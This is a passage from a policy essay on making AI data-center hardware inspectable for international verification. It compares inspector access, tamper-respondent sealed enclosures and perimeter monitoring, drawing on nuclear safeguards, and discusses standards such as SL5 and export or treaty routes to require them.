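A manufacturer could find out which features matter most before committing to any. Engineers and safeguards staff at Atomic Energy of Canada ranked the ways someone might divert material from a planned reactor, then looked for design changes that would help both the IAEA and the operator. According to Lockwood and colleagues, the exercise took little time or money. NVIDIA's engineers could do the same for a compute tray by listing the places where someone could hide a network adapter.

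### Requiring easy access

Operators lose money whenever an accelerator is idle, so they want trays that technicians can remove quickly. Requiring access for inspectors would extend work that manufacturers are already doing. Aarne sees commercial reasons for going further, because an operator that can prove how its data center works may find it easier to win customers' trust and deploy systems abroad.

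But a rack that is quick to repair is not always easy to inspect. A technician who replaces a whole tray doesn't need to see the chips. A manufacturer could make replacement faster by permanently joining more parts, which would make the inside of the tray harder to examine. A requirement would therefore have to specify what the inspector must be able to reach, because "easy to service" would be too vague.

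Supporters of sealed enclosures object that a lid that opens easily for an inspector also opens easily for a tamperer. This matters most when the tamperer is an intruder or a dishonest technician, who may have only a few minutes alone with a tray and might be stopped by a harder lid. An operator who wants to cheat has months, so a lid that saves ten minutes makes no difference to them, but it does help inspectors, who have many trays to open in a short visit. Easy access is therefore a bigger problem for protecting the operator's secrets than for catching a dishonest operator, and seal points reduce the problem in both cases.

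Cost is a harder objection to answer. Peter Friend of the uranium enrichment company URENCO told the 2010 meeting that it would rather have frequent visits than intrusive, untested monitoring equipment. URENCO worried about higher construction costs and delays, especially because many of its competitors' plants had no international inspections. NVIDIA could make the same objection if a rule covered its racks but not Huawei's. The best answer is to apply the rule to every manufacturer, though that would be hard to negotiate.

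Manufacturers will also want to protect trade secrets. URENCO had the same concern about its centrifuges, so it agreed on precise routes for inspectors and moved instrument displays that showed sensitive data. A rack manufacturer could cover a secret part, or deposit X-ray images of it with a third party that would show inspectors only how the part in an inspected rack differed from those images. Inspectors would still have to be sure that nothing undeclared was under a cover.

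### Sealing the trays

The opposite approach is to keep everybody out with hardware that reacts to interference by itself, for example by deleting keys, instead of only leaving evidence for an inspector. O'Gara and colleagues call such hardware tamper-respondent, and some commercial security modules already work this way.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an enclosure that holds an AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor", through which all information entering or leaving the chip must pass. If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, they trigger a circuit that erases the secrets on both the AI chip and the guarantee processor, including the key used to sign attestations. The circuit could also blow tiny fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

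The sensors might be a mesh of fine conductors around the chip. Cutting or drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties. The mesh needs power to react, so the enclosure would need a battery during shipping and power cuts. O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative that works without a battery. Small manufacturing differences make each enclosure electrically unique, and the chip calculates its secret key from measurements of these differences at startup. If someone has drilled into the enclosure, the measurements change, so the chip calculates the wrong key and cannot decrypt the data stored inside.

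Heat makes this harder for AI chips than for security modules, which use far less power. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes several arrangements. The protective layer could go between the chip and the cold plate, where it would have to conduct heat well. The enclosure could instead include the cold plate, with coolant tubes passing through the enclosure wall. Or the coolant inside could circulate in a closed loop and transfer its heat to the rack's coolant through a heat exchanger in the wall.

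A closed inner loop leaves no pipe for a tamperer to reach through, but its coolant must be warmer than the operator's water for heat to cross the exchanger. If the exchanger needs a 5 °C difference, chips designed for 45 °C coolant would need water at 40 °C. The operator would have to cool its water further or let the chips run hotter.

Repairs are a bigger difficulty. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says a large enclosure that nobody can open is feasible only if failures that need repair are extremely rare. Suppose 3% of accelerators fail each year. The chance that at least one fails within a year is 3% for an enclosure with one accelerator, 11% for a tray of four and 89% for a rack of 72. In a hall with 1,800 sealed compute trays, about 200 would have a failure each year, and those trays would also contain about 600 working accelerators. The operator could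 run the affected trays with fewer accelerators or send them to a factory that both sides trust to open and reseal them. Single-chip enclosures would waste much less, but the network cards and cables would be outside them.

False alarms would also cost money. If one enclosure in 1,000 wrongly disabled its chip each year, a hall with 7,200 separately enclosed accelerators would lose about seven a year, or up to $400,000 of hardware at a rack price of $4 million. Pumps, warm coolant and technicians' handling could all set off a sensitive mesh, so somebody would first have to measure the false-alarm rate in a working rack.

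Supporters of access can also reply that a seal preserves whatever was inside when it was applied. *Safeguards by Design for SMRs* (2024) describes this problem with small modular reactors, which a factory may seal with the fuel inside and export whole. If the factory is in a country with nuclear weapons, that country does not have to let the IAEA check the fuel before it leaves. The IAEA may then have trouble verifying the fuel after delivery unless it has already received design information. A sealed compute tray would pose the same problem unless inspectors watched the assembly or opened a random sample of finished trays.

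*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues for a less demanding standard, in which hardware must reliably show tampering, as in IAEA verification, but need not make it impossible. For a rack, that would favor an enclosure that records each opening over one that destroys a chip when opened. The operator could still make repairs, and the inspector could compare the record with the repair log. The recording enclosure would offer less protection against a thief, who may not care about leaving a trace.

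### Spending on the perimeter instead

Some researchers would rather leave the racks as they are and spend the money on perimeter monitoring. Their strongest argument is that a redesign would take too long. Ansari cites an estimate that governance mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, which means between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 if work began at the end of 2026. MIRI's enclosures and filters could go around existing racks for a small fraction of the racks' price.

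The time estimate is for mechanisms inside chips, though, so it is not an argument against adding a hole for a seal or a pocket for a thermometer. Inspectors would still have to open some trays to look for connections that bypass the perimeter.

MIRI also suggests changing the cooling, because coolant can carry sound and electrical signals out of the enclosure. The coolant would fall through open air inside a transparent tank, which would break the signal path and expose any cable hidden in the pipe. The tank would let air into the coolant, and a pump would have to restore the pressure afterwards. Fitting the tank into an existing hall could be difficult, but engineers planning a new hall could leave room for it. MIRI recommends making the inspectors' own equipment easy to inspect, for reasons that also apply to compute trays.

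A sensible program would use parts of all three approaches. Most of the early money should go to the perimeter because it works with existing racks. Manufacturers should add seal points and thermometer pockets to the next suitable model, since these cost little and don't react to false alarms. Enclosures that destroy keys make the most sense around the small circuit that holds the signing key. The heat there is easier to manage, and a false alarm would at worst mean issuing a new key. Sealing whole trays should wait until someone has shown that the trays rarely need repair.

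### Who could require it

Large buyers could ask for these features in their purchase contracts, but they would have to ask early. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, warn that hardware security features take years to develop and that a buyer who misses the design stage cannot influence the result. Buyers are also the companies that would be inspected, so although they have good reason to pay for protection against theft, they have less reason to pay for features that help inspectors.

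The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data center hardware designs, already has some of the organization this would need. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, the group launched an auditing program called S.A.F.E. in 2023, in which approved outside reviewers examine hardware and firmware and publish reports. In January 2026 it added S.O.L.I.D., a set of security requirements for specific kinds of device. Requirements like these could cover seal points and reference images. The group's members include manufacturers, who could say what is practical. However, a company that disliked a requirement could probably ignore it unless buyers insisted.

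The SL5 standard comes closer to what an inspector would want. SL5, or Security Level 5, means protection that could plausibly stop the most capable states from stealing or sabotaging advanced AI models. A nonprofit task force wrote the standard with help from AI companies and published it in March 2026 as a preliminary draft, version 0.1. Several of its provisions bear on racks:

- Accelerators with access to the protected models must have tamper protection wherever they hold unencrypted data.
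- The operator tests a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that they produce valid attestations, reject unsigned firmware and keep the host computer out of their protected memory.
- The operator physically inspects critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards.
- Racks that process the protected models go inside shielded enclosures.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard lists radiographic examination, material analysis and electrical testing as examples of suitable techniques, although MIRI describes it as requiring X-rays. The draft deals with how an operator protects itself, and none of its supply-chain rules requires a manufacturer to make racks that a foreign or government inspector can examine. The guidance it builds on allows, but does not require, assessments by independent outsiders.

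Parts of the draft would hinder inspectors. It bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones in the protected areas, which, read literally, would rule out an inspector's camera in the aisle and a radio sensor inside a tray. A shielded enclosure could also hide the seals on the tray fronts unless someone opened its door. Anyone without the highest clearance also needs a constant escort in the protected areas, though an inspectorate could accept that. If governments want the same building to be both secure and open to inspection, the people writing the two sets of rules will have to work on them together.

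*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft that the US standards agency NIST published for comment in July, analyzes threats and security gaps and makes basic recommendations. A workshop agenda published by NIST (2026) lists talks on SL5, on a standard for the lower level SL3 from the research organization RAND, and on a security framework from CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards. An inspectorate could propose physical features for these drafts. Aarne argues that precise standards have to come first, because lawmakers cannot mandate something, and states cannot agree on it, until someone has specified it.

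Export licenses could then make a standard binding fairly quickly. The US government could grant them only for racks with seal points and published reference images, and officials could check for both before shipment. Manufacturers might well put these features in every rack to avoid making two versions, in which case American data centers would get them too. But a license condition would not bind Chinese manufacturers, and it would give foreign buyers a reason to prefer Chinese racks.

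A treaty could cover both sides by copying the nuclear rule and requiring each state to submit design information for every rack model and every hall, but with a deadline earlier than 180 days before construction. Because manufacturers would not be parties to the treaty, each state would also need a domestic law requiring them to supply the information. The inspectorate would have to publish its requirements early. Participants at the 2010 meeting complained that nuclear designers got little advance guidance, partly because the IAEA keeps its approach to each type of facility confidential. An AI inspectorate could publish the design features it needs and still keep secret which trays it will choose and how it will examine them.

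Treaty negotiators should not count on sophisticated new chips being ready in time. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed widely about whether hardware-based verification between rival states is feasible. The most optimistic estimated that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and the most pessimistic said it is totally impossible.
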